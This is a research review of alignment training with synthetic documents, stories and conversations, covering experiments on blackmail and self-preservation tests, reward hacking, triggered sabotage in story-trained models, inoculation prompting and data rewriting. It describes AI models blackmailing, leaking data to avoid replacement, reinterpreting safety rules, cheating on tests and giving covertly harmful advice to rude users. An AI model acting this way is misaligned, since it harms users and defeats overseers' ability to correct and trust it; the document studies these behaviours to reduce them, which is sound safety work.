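One Llama model was first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and another on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. Both were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

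Li and colleagues then used the method on more serious behaviour. They wrote principles about self-preservation and had a model turn them into documents. The principles explain how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. They also draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The researchers trained models on the documents, then on short conversations that followed the principles.

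The tests resembled the blackmail scenario, but the harmful ways to avoid being replaced included leaking confidential data. The short conversations contained no long tasks or hidden opportunities of this kind.

| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

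Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. Apparently a model can learn the reasons for good conduct without acting on them, or learn to behave well in easy conversations but not in harder situations.

Models trained on 41 million tokens of the documents also needed fewer conversations, doing as well as others trained on 10 to 60 times as many. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a misalignment rate near zero without the documents. Developers may be able to supply the reasons in either documents or conversations, as long as they supply enough of them.

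### More reasons or more rules?

If a rule leaves too much open, a developer can explain it or add detail. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three sets of principles that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many subrules. The explained and subdivided versions were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text from each.

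Adding reasons and adding more detailed rules both lowered misalignment, which is a problem for the view that reasons have a special power to teach. Detailed rules work somewhat like the extra near misses in Goldman and Kearns's theory of teaching, each of which marks another part of the boundary. Reasons may let the learner work out parts of the boundary that nobody has marked.

The difference was clearest in what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, when a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule such as "protect the company's records" might seem to justify locking out a manager who plans to replace the system. The rule is harder to read that way if it comes with the explanation that the records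 exist so the manager can make informed decisions.

### Good characters without a temptation

Anthropic also tested stories much closer to diffuse portrayals. In the first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a pretrained model the constitution and had it write stories about superintelligent AIs that live by it. The stories didn't focus on blackmail or the other test situations. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations significantly reduced misalignment compared with training on the conversations alone.

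In a later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, AIs with good "mental health" set reasonable boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. When Kutasov and colleagues added these stories to the documents they were already using, blackmail and other misbehaviour in the honeypot tests fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The largest reductions from document training came from combining stories with documents about the constitution. One collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection that emphasised positive stories cut it from 65% to 19%. The documents that worked best resembled ordinary published text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of discussion lets a model explore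 the principles, whereas a list only gives it instructions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that declining teaches better than generic virtue. The 10,000 ordinary refusals closely matched the tests and reduced misalignment by a factor of about 1.5. Stories about other subjects reduced it by a similar or larger factor. The experiments had different starting points, so the figures can't rank the methods, but a model can evidently learn to decline a bad action more often without seeing examples of that action being declined.

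The stories don't show that example B would work as well, though, because they include the character's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories makes them work. They believe the characters' psychological health matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Tice and colleagues got poor results from long stories about good AIs, so not every such story seems to help. Stories can teach some traits without stating reasons. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), an assistant picked up characters' preferences from stories that showed those preferences only through body language and manner.

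A study of attitudes to risk also supports describing a character rather than listing what it does. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of an agent that dislikes gambling with its money and other resources, then trained four models to act as though the description were always in their prompt. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures beginning with "Whenever".

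Adding worked examples to the descriptions usually made the results worse. In one example, the agent takes a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100, which the formula in the description values at about $38. By near-miss reasoning, an example this close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable gambles should be especially useful. But the descriptions contained at most four examples, and the amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. An attitude to gambling is also easier to state exactly than honesty is, so examples may have less to add.

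### Do reasons matter inside documents?

The clearest evidence that refusals with reasons teach better than bare refusals comes from chat transcripts, where the model learns to produce the assistant's answers. In a synthetic document, the reasons usually belong to a character or a narrator. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice et al., 2026) tested reasoning in documents directly and found little benefit.

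They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write documents about AIs and the values in Anthropic's constitution, each with a block of explicit reasoning. They trained some models on the complete documents and others on versions without that block. Removing the blocks cut the collection by nearly half, from 258 million tokens to 137 million. All the models had 120 billion parameters and were far larger than those Tice and colleagues had trained earlier.

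Midtraining on either version reduced blackmail by about 18 percentage points compared with a model that wasn't trained on the documents. The reasoning made no difference on most tests and no lasting difference on any. Immediately after midtraining, models trained on the reasoning were more likely to choose an option that was compliant but ethically worse. Cho and colleagues conclude that including the constitution's content matters more than how it is structured.

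This result goes against the prediction that removing reasons from otherwise identical documents would make them less effective. But the shortened documents still described the constitution's values, so they may have conveyed much of the reasoning indirectly. Cho and colleagues also suspect that they didn't specify the added reasoning precisely enough for it to teach anything different. Their result weakens the case for adding long deliberation to a document, but it doesn't show whether a refusal needs a sentence explaining it.

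Their conclusion also suggests another reading of Anthropic's results. The rewritten advice, the stories and the documents all drew on the constitution, and they may have worked more because they conveyed its content than because of the form of the reasoning. The ordinary refusals kept repeating one small part of that content.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* compares two ways of training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain good traits. One uses documents describing a world in which Gemini has these traits, and the other uses conversations in which it shows them. The researchers tested the model in situations such as a threat to its autonomy and a therapy session with a client who has delusions. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the conversations.

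The documents were much better at teaching the model to state the traits, but early versions of the model could state them without reliably acting on them. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that documents need conversations to go with them. It is also a reason not to judge choice-point documents by whether a model can repeat the reasons they give.

Google DeepMind also tried a form of preference training that paired each good answer with one written without the trait. This sometimes worked slightly better than imitating the good answers, but it was harder to keep stable. Contrasting good answers with worse ones therefore added little here, although the worse ones weren't necessarily near misses.

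Before writing each document, the researchers decided which trait it should show, what Gemini would do because of that trait, and how the text would convey the reason. They found this useful but didn't run a controlled comparison. They also didn't compare documents that show a refusal with documents that show only good character.

The researchers did find that reasonable examples can add up to a bad lesson. In an early attempt to teach a model good judgment about when to act, they used many conversations in which it asked the user to clarify an unclear request. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers suspect that too many examples of the form "if X then Y" teach a model to do Y even when X is false. Examples in which every AI faces a temptation and reasons its way out could likewise produce an assistant that deliberates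 about ethics during routine tasks, such as entering a refund.

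## Do the effects reach new situations and survive further training?

Tice and colleagues found that choice-point documents changed small models' answers, and that much of the effect survived ordinary post-training. Anthropic has also reported that gains from its own documents can last through reinforcement learning. But the benefit has often shrunk or vanished in larger models and on less familiar tests, and a few later examples of the opposite behavior can undo it.

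### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI repeated the experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' choice-point documents, about 340 million tokens, in which the AI declines a bad action. A second trained on as many documents in which the AI takes the bad action, and a third skipped this stage. In one document from the first set, an outline for a film, an AI called Astra checks another AI's code and chooses honesty over deception. In one from the second set, a news feature, a similar AI finds a subtle security flaw and keeps quiet about it.

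OpenAI then gave all three models the same post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training, so that any difference in behavior would come from the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

| Test | Which model behaved better |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' two-option questions | Good documents, then no documents, then bad documents |
| Blackmail scenario | Good documents rather than bad |
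| Difficult trade-offs in health, law and other fields | Bad documents rather than good |
| Five other chat tests | Good and bad documents about equal |
| Agent tasks, on average | No significant difference between the three |

The expected order appeared only on the questions, which were closest to the documents. The gaps there were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions drawn from textbook material. The agent tasks gave the models chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming problems. The model trained on good documents did best on two of these tasks, which tested for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on one that involved checking a long document.

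The blackmail result fits the prediction that choice-point documents help most when a model faces a real temptation, but the agent tasks also offered temptations, and the documents made no overall difference there. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which conduct didn't improve during reinforcement learning. On the other chat tests, reinforcement learning may have taught the models most of what the documents could have.

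Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn from seeing an AI decline a bad action. On every chat test, the models trained on good documents and on bad documents both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misconduct more salient, which would help the model learn good conduct from later training. In that case, raising the possibility of a bad action would matter more than showing an AI reject it. However, the third model had no extra documents on any subject, so OpenAI can't rule out some other effect of the additional training.

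OpenAI calls these results early and gives several reasons for caution. It tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may have been too few, and documents might have a more lasting effect earlier in training. The documents might also have made models better at noticing that they were being tested, which would make the scores harder to interpret. Safety training, which finished assistants normally receive, could strengthen or weaken the documents' effect.

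### Behaviour under pressure

Training on Cho and colleagues' documents about Anthropic's constitution reduced blackmail in a much larger model. Two later papers are less encouraging about how well that training holds up. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* summarises Cho and colleagues' results as positive in several settings, but weaker after fine-tuning in cases where a model had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict.

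*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a new test of the 120-billion-parameter models that Cho and colleagues released. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the constitutional documents averaged 94 on three measures of alignment, including consistency under pressure, and the control model averaged 93. There was little room for improvement because the control's score was already close to 100.

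The researchers also tried *grafting*, which means adding the parameter changes from midtraining to a model that has already been post-trained. The grafted model averaged 98, so the documents had taught something useful, and fine-tuning may have hidden or erased much of it.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini on conversations that each contained a single request for advice and a single reply, then tested it under pressure. In one test, another model had five turns to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and before each turn it chose whether to push harder, ease off or change its approach. Some faults, such as abandoning an opinion because the user disagrees, only appear in a longer exchange.

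This points to a gap in choice-point documents like example A, where the system declines once and the story ends. In a longer version, the manager's deputy could ask for the false date, offer a plausible excuse when the system refuses, and then threaten to replace the system. The system would have to keep refusing as the reasons to give in changed.

### Can documents change what later training teaches?

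Later training sometimes rewards bad behaviour by accident. A model may learn *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program stop before the tests run. This can lead to misconduct in other areas, as training on insecure code does. Developers can reduce the spread through *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it is no longer a sign of bad character.

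Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as helpful because it shows developers the flaws in their tests. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating.

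The documents led the model to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and to judge its own cheating more favourably. Yet once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Inoculation prompting prevented most of the harm.

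Jose and Stastny had more success with an association the model didn't already make. They wrote documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model judged actions this way much more often when answering ethical questions. Their explanation is that documents can add an association more easily than override one. They tested only one model and one set of problems, and they don't claim to know exactly what makes an association hard to change.

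In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token with no prior associations to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary. They trained the model on documents about a "quarantine" mode, in which AIs may misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in the prompt to show that this mode was on.

With the token removed, the model misbehaved in 17% of cases on broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had received the harmful advice without the documents. Prompts that resembled the training prompts brought some of the misconduct back. The method also didn't work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting, which is much simpler, was about as good on the broader tests and better at preventing harmful advice.

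If new associations are easier to teach, developers may find it harder to persuade a model that AIs in general are trustworthy, because so much fiction suggests the opposite, than to give a good character to a particular assistant. But even new associations don't always carry over. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* includes a repeat, on six models, of Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese preferences. The question was whether documents and conversations together did more than the sum of their separate effects, which the researchers measured as

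(both) − (conversations only) − (documents only) + (neither).

A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the documents about American culture had this effect and those about affordability did not. In Mistral Nemo, it was the other way round.

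### The ship dispatcher

The main experiments in the same paper, from September 2026, use an invented world to avoid existing associations. AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and their motive can be either to obey a charter meant to share work fairly or to maximise profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. Price plays no part in the charter. A clerk seeking profit always picks the cheapest crew, because the payment for each voyage is fixed.

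In one of the paper's training examples, a voyage has a difficulty of 4, so the charter requires a skill of at least 4.

| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

The clerk picks Kest, the only crew that qualifies under the charter and also the cheapest. This demonstration is *ambiguous*, because the clerk would make the same choice whether it was following the charter or seeking profit. Now suppose the docket were the same except that Uvara asked for 270 coins. Uvara would be the more profitable choice, but Kest would still be the only crew that qualifies. That demonstration would be *decisive*, because the clerk's choice would reveal its motive.

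The researchers trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who seek profit, or unrelated text. Each set of clerk documents came to 190 million tokens, counting repeats. The researchers then trained every version on some ordinary conversations, followed by 8,192 demonstrations, most of which gave only the name of a crew as the answer. They tested the models on dockets where following the charter and seeking profit lead to different choices of crew. On average, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

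The table shows how often each version chose the charter's crew.

| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% replaced by profit-seeking choices | 2% replaced by charter-following choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When all the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents determined which goal each model followed. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But replacing 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations with profit-seeking choices cut the charter model's rate to 13%. Increasing the charter documents to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17%.

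The opposite change was smaller. After 164 charter-following demonstrations, the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, and the charter's crew 38% of the time. It still chose the cheapest crew more often, although the paper describes the result as a reversal in both directions.

The charter model knew the charter's rules equally well before and after the 164 examples, and it was about equally likely to say that it preferred following rules to making money, so talking to it would not have revealed the change in its behavior. Google DeepMind's early models had shown a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

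The examples also made the model respond to price. It had kept choosing the charter's crew however expensive that crew became, but afterwards it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. This resembles McDowell's distinction between silencing a consideration and weighing it against others, although choices alone can't show how the model reached them.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without contrary examples. The researchers rewarded a smaller Gemma model for correct answers on ambiguous dockets. When it answered without written reasoning, charter documents increased charter-following by only 8 percentage points, and the model still tended to choose the cheapest crew. When it reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules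 or was not applying them.

### Rules that no demonstration showed

A developer can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so documents would be most valuable if they taught rules that later training leaves out. To test this, the researchers used only demonstrations that followed the charter, but made sure that two of its seven rules for choosing a crew never affected the answer. The two rules were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break that favours crews whose work has been deferred most often.

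The models followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. They were much less reliable on the other two.

| Model | Followed the undemonstrated rules after unrelated text | Followed them after charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The charter documents helped, particularly in the larger model, but even that model got nearly half of these cases wrong.

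About half of the documents worked through a particular case. In one memo, four crews are tied on voyages that year and on days since their last job. A staff member tries to assign the voyage to Foxstar because of its registry number. A supervisor corrects this and chooses Pearltide, which has had the most deferrals. The other documents described the rules and their purpose without following a case through to a decision.

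The researchers then replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of description. They report that this reduced the benefit of midtraining "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could refer to the share lost or the share kept. If GLM lost 73% of the benefit, it would follow the rules about 28% of the time. If it kept 73%, it would follow them about 44% of the time. Gemma would follow them about 33% of the time if it lost 35% of the benefit, and about 30% if it kept 35%. On either reading, the models learned less from descriptions than from worked cases, but the loss for GLM could be modest or severe.

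In a separate experiment on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, researchers removed the worked cases for every rule and used only ambiguous demonstrations. The model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with worked cases and 22% after training on unrelated text. The worked cases accounted for about two thirds of the improvement over unrelated text. This supports showing an AI making a particular decision, as choice-point documents do, rather than only describing its principles.

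Fine-tuning can also make a model follow a rule less often without contradicting the rule. The researchers invented a version of the programming language Python with unusual rules, such as writing "AND" in capitals. They described eight of these rules in documents and demonstrated four of them. As the models trained on the demonstrations, they used the other four rules less and less. The largest model's use of them fell from 75% to 50% after 1,024 examples, and the smallest model's from 48% to 9%.

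The models may have treated the absence of those four rules as evidence that good programs don't need them, roughly as the size principle would suggest. If the same happens with conduct, thousands of everyday conversations could weaken a lesson about temptation simply because none of them contains a temptation, much as everyday conversations weakened the lesson about animals in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment.

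### What a few decisive examples can do

A good learner should respond strongly to the 164 short answers, even though this means they could outweigh millions of tokens of documents. A clerk devoted to the charter would almost never choose a cheaper crew that the charter rules out, so each such choice is strong evidence that the clerk's motive is profit, and 164 of them leave little doubt. Even 8,000 ambiguous demonstrations provide almost no evidence about which motive is the right one, because each is about equally likely under either motive.

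The same sensitivity can help a developer. The next table compares charter documents with 164 decisive charter-following demonstrations. The documents totalled 50 million tokens for the smallest model and 190 million for the others.

| Model | Documents only | Decisive demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 85% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 77% | 92% |

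All the models also trained on about 8,000 ambiguous demonstrations. Adding a few decisive answers had about as much effect as adding a very large collection of documents, and using both worked best. This is the clearest evidence from language models for the near-miss argument's central claim, that an example that fits only one of two explanations can teach far more than many examples that fit both.

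But these demonstrations closely resembled the test. They showed the model doing the same job in the same format, whereas a choice-point document usually shows another AI in a different situation. The experiment also measured a choice between two invented procedures, and most conditions had only one training run. The results support demonstrating the right choice where motives conflict, but they don't show that a lesson about ships or invoices would carry over to blackmail.

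Contrary examples did less damage in a more realistic test. The researchers repeated Li and colleagues' experiment on self-preservation, but replaced some of the training conversations with ones that violated its principles. For Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rate rose as follows:

| Conversations that violated the principles | Misalignment rate with the documents | Misalignment rate without them |
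|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | Higher than with the documents |

With 2% bad conversations, the documents still cut misalignment by about half. At 20%, misalignment returned to its rate before any of this training. Another model, Qwen3-32B, didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations were bad. One likely reason is that the remaining conversations supported the principles, while nearly all the ship demonstrations were neutral. Decisive good examples may therefore protect a model against bad ones better than a larger number of examples that any motive could explain.

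The ship experiments left out the documents most relevant here, ones designed to show a clerk noticing a cheaper crew and turning it down. The researchers' instructions for the charter documents never included a conflict between the charter and profit. A fairer test of choice-point documents would add such a refusal to half of the worked cases, keep the length the same, and see which model better withstood the 164 profit-seeking examples.

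Developers also need to check their own post-training for examples that teach the opposite behavior. A programming exercise with a faulty test can reward a model for cheating, and so can a grader that scores a confident false answer above an honest admission of failure. If 2% of exercises are enough to change a model's apparent motive, fixing them could do more good than writing another hundred million tokens about honest AIs.

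## Can describing a bad action teach it?

A choice-point document has to describe the action its AI rejects, and training on a text makes similar text more likely, so the document could teach that action. People can also take the wrong lesson from a warning, as the signs at the Petrified Forest and some refusal training in schools suggest. For language models, the danger is clearest when a text contains a full example of the bad action, even with a warning. Describing the action and then rejecting it looks much safer, and some knowledge of bad conduct may even help later training.

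### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

O'Brien and colleagues cite *Negation Neglect*, a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models have trouble learning negated and conditional statements from pretraining-style text. This includes statements about conduct that matters for safety. If a model misses the "not" in "the system did not falsify the date", the sentence becomes an example of falsifying dates.

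Warnings can fail in a similar way. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on clean code mixed with a small amount of other material. The models then wrote the kinds of programs that often contain security flaws, such as database queries.

| Material added to the clean code | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
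| Vulnerable code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without any code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions, such as fiction about hackers | 23.3% |
| More secure code | 10.0% |
| No fine-tuning at all | 16.7% |

The warnings made no statistically detectable difference, and the model trained on them copied them into all its answers. Enkhbayar attributes this to models learning what tends to follow a piece of text, not why somebody put it there. In this training data, vulnerable code followed the words "DO NOT USE".

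In a choice-point document, a refusal follows the description of the bad option, so the same kind of learning should teach a model to refuse when a bad option comes up. The equivalent in programming would be a comment that names the insecure method and explains the danger, followed by a secure program. Enkhbayar didn't test that. With the closest material, the prose about flaws, the rate of vulnerable code doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. But every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30. If each comes from 30 answers, the number of vulnerable answers rose from 5 to 10, which could easily be chance.

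Enkhbayar also examined a second small model and found that some internal features were active whether it wrote vulnerable code with or without a warning. The paper concludes that models don't separate describing a bad action from performing it. However, the model wrote the code in both cases, so the overlap is little evidence about text that only mentions a flaw. Larger models may also understand warnings better than these did.

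A writer can reduce the risk by relying less on negation. "The system doesn't falsify the date" depends on the single word "doesn't", so it is safer to describe what the system does, as in "The system leaves the date alone and tells the manager."

Technical detail is a separate risk. Jose and Stastny's documents, which presented reward hacking as helpful, also made their model learn to hack sooner and more reliably. In nearly every training run, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny think the approving tone and the factual information about how the hacks work both contributed. A document that condemned the same hacks might still supply that information. Example A teaches no new technique, because any system that can edit a date already knows how. A story about disabling a monitoring system could leave out the method and still show the choice.

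### Who should decline, and who should misbehave?

*Story Imprinting* shows that a few bad examples can be enough to teach a model a bad action. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving everyday advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a friendly, knowledgeable helper, who then begins to give subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. In the other 5,900, everyone is polite and the advice is good.

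Another model then played a user who wanted advice on situations absent from the stories. The sabotaging assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, but in none when the user stayed polite. A developer who tested it only with polite users would have missed the problem. After training on polite stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

The assistant copied some human characters in these stories more than others. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a different model, Kimi-K2.6, on equal numbers of stories about helpful and dismissive people. When told not to do something, the helpful characters start talking about bees and the dismissive ones start talking about crows. A second version swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive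 characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was much smaller, about 30% to 20%, when polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters.

Even incidental resemblance seems to affect which habits a model adopts. In another set of stories, characters differed only in their university, which the narration revealed through objects such as a branded cup. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the habit of the others.

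These results partly support the prediction that a character influences an assistant more when the two are alike. But in preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans. How a character treats people may matter more than whether it is an AI.

The character who declines should therefore be helpful, polite and knowledgeable, as the assistant is meant to be. The same character should not also misbehave, even if provoked or sorry afterwards. The legend of George Washington and the cherry tree encouraged children to confess, but a similar story about the bookkeeping system would have to show a likeable assistant falsifying a record before confessing.

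If a story needs a wrongdoer, a cold or hostile one is a better choice, but still not a safe one. The assistant showed the dismissive characters' habit 10% of the time, and when a system prompt made it dismissive, it showed that habit more often than the other. The model had learned both habits and used whichever suited the character it was playing.

The sabotage also depended on its trigger, and good conduct might too. If the AIs in a set of documents decline bad actions only when someone threatens to replace them, a model could learn to be honest mainly under threat. Varying the circumstances would make that less likely.

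These experiments trained models almost entirely on stories, whereas real training mixes stories with far more of other text. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary conversations. But in a model without post-training, a mixture closer to real pretraining data substantially weakened the transfer from characters to the model.

### Documents about misbehaving AIs

Tice and colleagues ran a much larger test of the effect of training on documents that show AIs misbehaving. Using the same scenarios as their choice-point documents, they generated documents in which the AI takes the bad action. They added these throughout training, only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens. The table gives the share of matched questions on which each model chose the bad option. When models were tested after post-training, the prompt described them as helpful, honest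 and harmless.

| Documents added to ordinary web text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| AI takes the bad action, throughout training | 51% | 21% |
| AI takes the bad action, midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| AI takes the bad action, final stage only | 74% | 43% |
| AI declines, throughout training | 9% | 9% |
| AI declines, midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
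| AI declines, final stage only | 0.9% | 9% |

Before post-training, documents about misbehaving AIs made every model worse on these questions, and they did far more harm when they came late in training. The model that received them throughout training was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, roughly ten times as many as the other two, but its rate of bad answers rose least. On questions without matching documents, its rate didn't rise at all, while the other two reached 60% and 68%. Recent training on these documents seems to have mattered more than the total amount.

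The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout started out slightly worse than the model without extra documents, but did better after post-training. The two models trained on such documents late also improved by more percentage points than the model without extra documents, but they started from such high rates that they remained worse. OpenAI's larger experiment was similarly puzzling, because even training on documents about bad AIs did not worsen results on the chat tests.

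The best of the models that read about bad AIs still chose the bad option more than twice as often as the model that read throughout training about AIs declining bad actions, so this isn't a reason to prefer documents about bad AIs. Tice and colleagues can't fully explain why the misalignment rate of the model that read about bad AIs throughout training fell substantially early in midtraining, although the share of such documents in its data hadn't changed. The models first practised multiple-choice questions in midtraining, so the earlier measurements may have been less reliable.

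### Why knowing about bad conduct might help

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes it easier for post-training to target. The idea comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100.

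| Method of correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

*Steering* means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with some trait, in this case toxicity, while the model generates text. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model that wasn't, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic.

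Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions, so rare concepts overlap with others. If a model has read very little toxic text, pushing it away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. In support of this, simple classifiers using the models' internal activity detected toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 4chan data than in one trained without it.

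The corrections support this account. Weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity on this test more than strong steering of the clean model did, and it damaged general text prediction much less. But steering worked best with about 10% abuse in the training data, and too much weakened the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning gained very little from the exposure, while preference training gained a lot. Including bad examples is therefore risky, because the benefit depends on what the developer does next. Abuse is also easier to recognise from its wording than deception is, so the result may not carry over to an AI that falsifies records in polite language.

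A developer can rewrite bad examples before training on them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had models rate web text for harmfulness and rewrite the harmful parts. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The most harmful texts became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. Another model then turned those dialogues into educational essays about ethics.

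The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. They then gave each model safety training and a little training in mathematics, which tends to weaken the safety training. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
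| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals with reasons | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays about ethics | 20.0% |

Removing everything harmful from the training data made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never seen what it was supposed to refuse. Training it on texts that described harm and explained what was wrong with it made it safer. This is better evidence for choice-point documents than the 4chan experiment, because those documents also raise a bad possibility in order to reject it. Maini and colleagues say the essays brought the largest gain, but their figures show a fall of 8.5 percentage points from the refusals and 5.1 from the essays. The comparison isn't fair, because the essays came last and reused the refusals' content. The refusals also concern users' requests rather than the assistant's own temptations.

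Maini and colleagues had more success with labels than Enkhbayar did. They inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote, they discarded continuations that made the marker likely to appear next. With this step added, only about 8% of harmful requests succeeded. Enkhbayar's model had also learned to connect its warnings with bad code, but nothing in the set-up used that connection to steer the model away from writing such code. Labels may not stop a model from learning bad content, but they can help a developer keep it out of the model's answers.

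### Bad conduct in a marked context

O'Brien and colleagues' inoculation midtraining also relies on a marker, but their documents show AIs misbehaving in full. In one, a user mentions jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI, in "quarantine" mode, blames sore muscles and recommends rest and ibuprofen. In a note, a researcher explains that the symptoms could mean a heart attack, and that outside this mode the AI would send the user to emergency care.

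If the mode is on during later training, the model should learn to link any bad conduct in the data to the mode and keep the useful lessons. This worked fairly well in the 120-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, it gave harmful advice in 21% of cases with the mode off, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. The model trained on the documents still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

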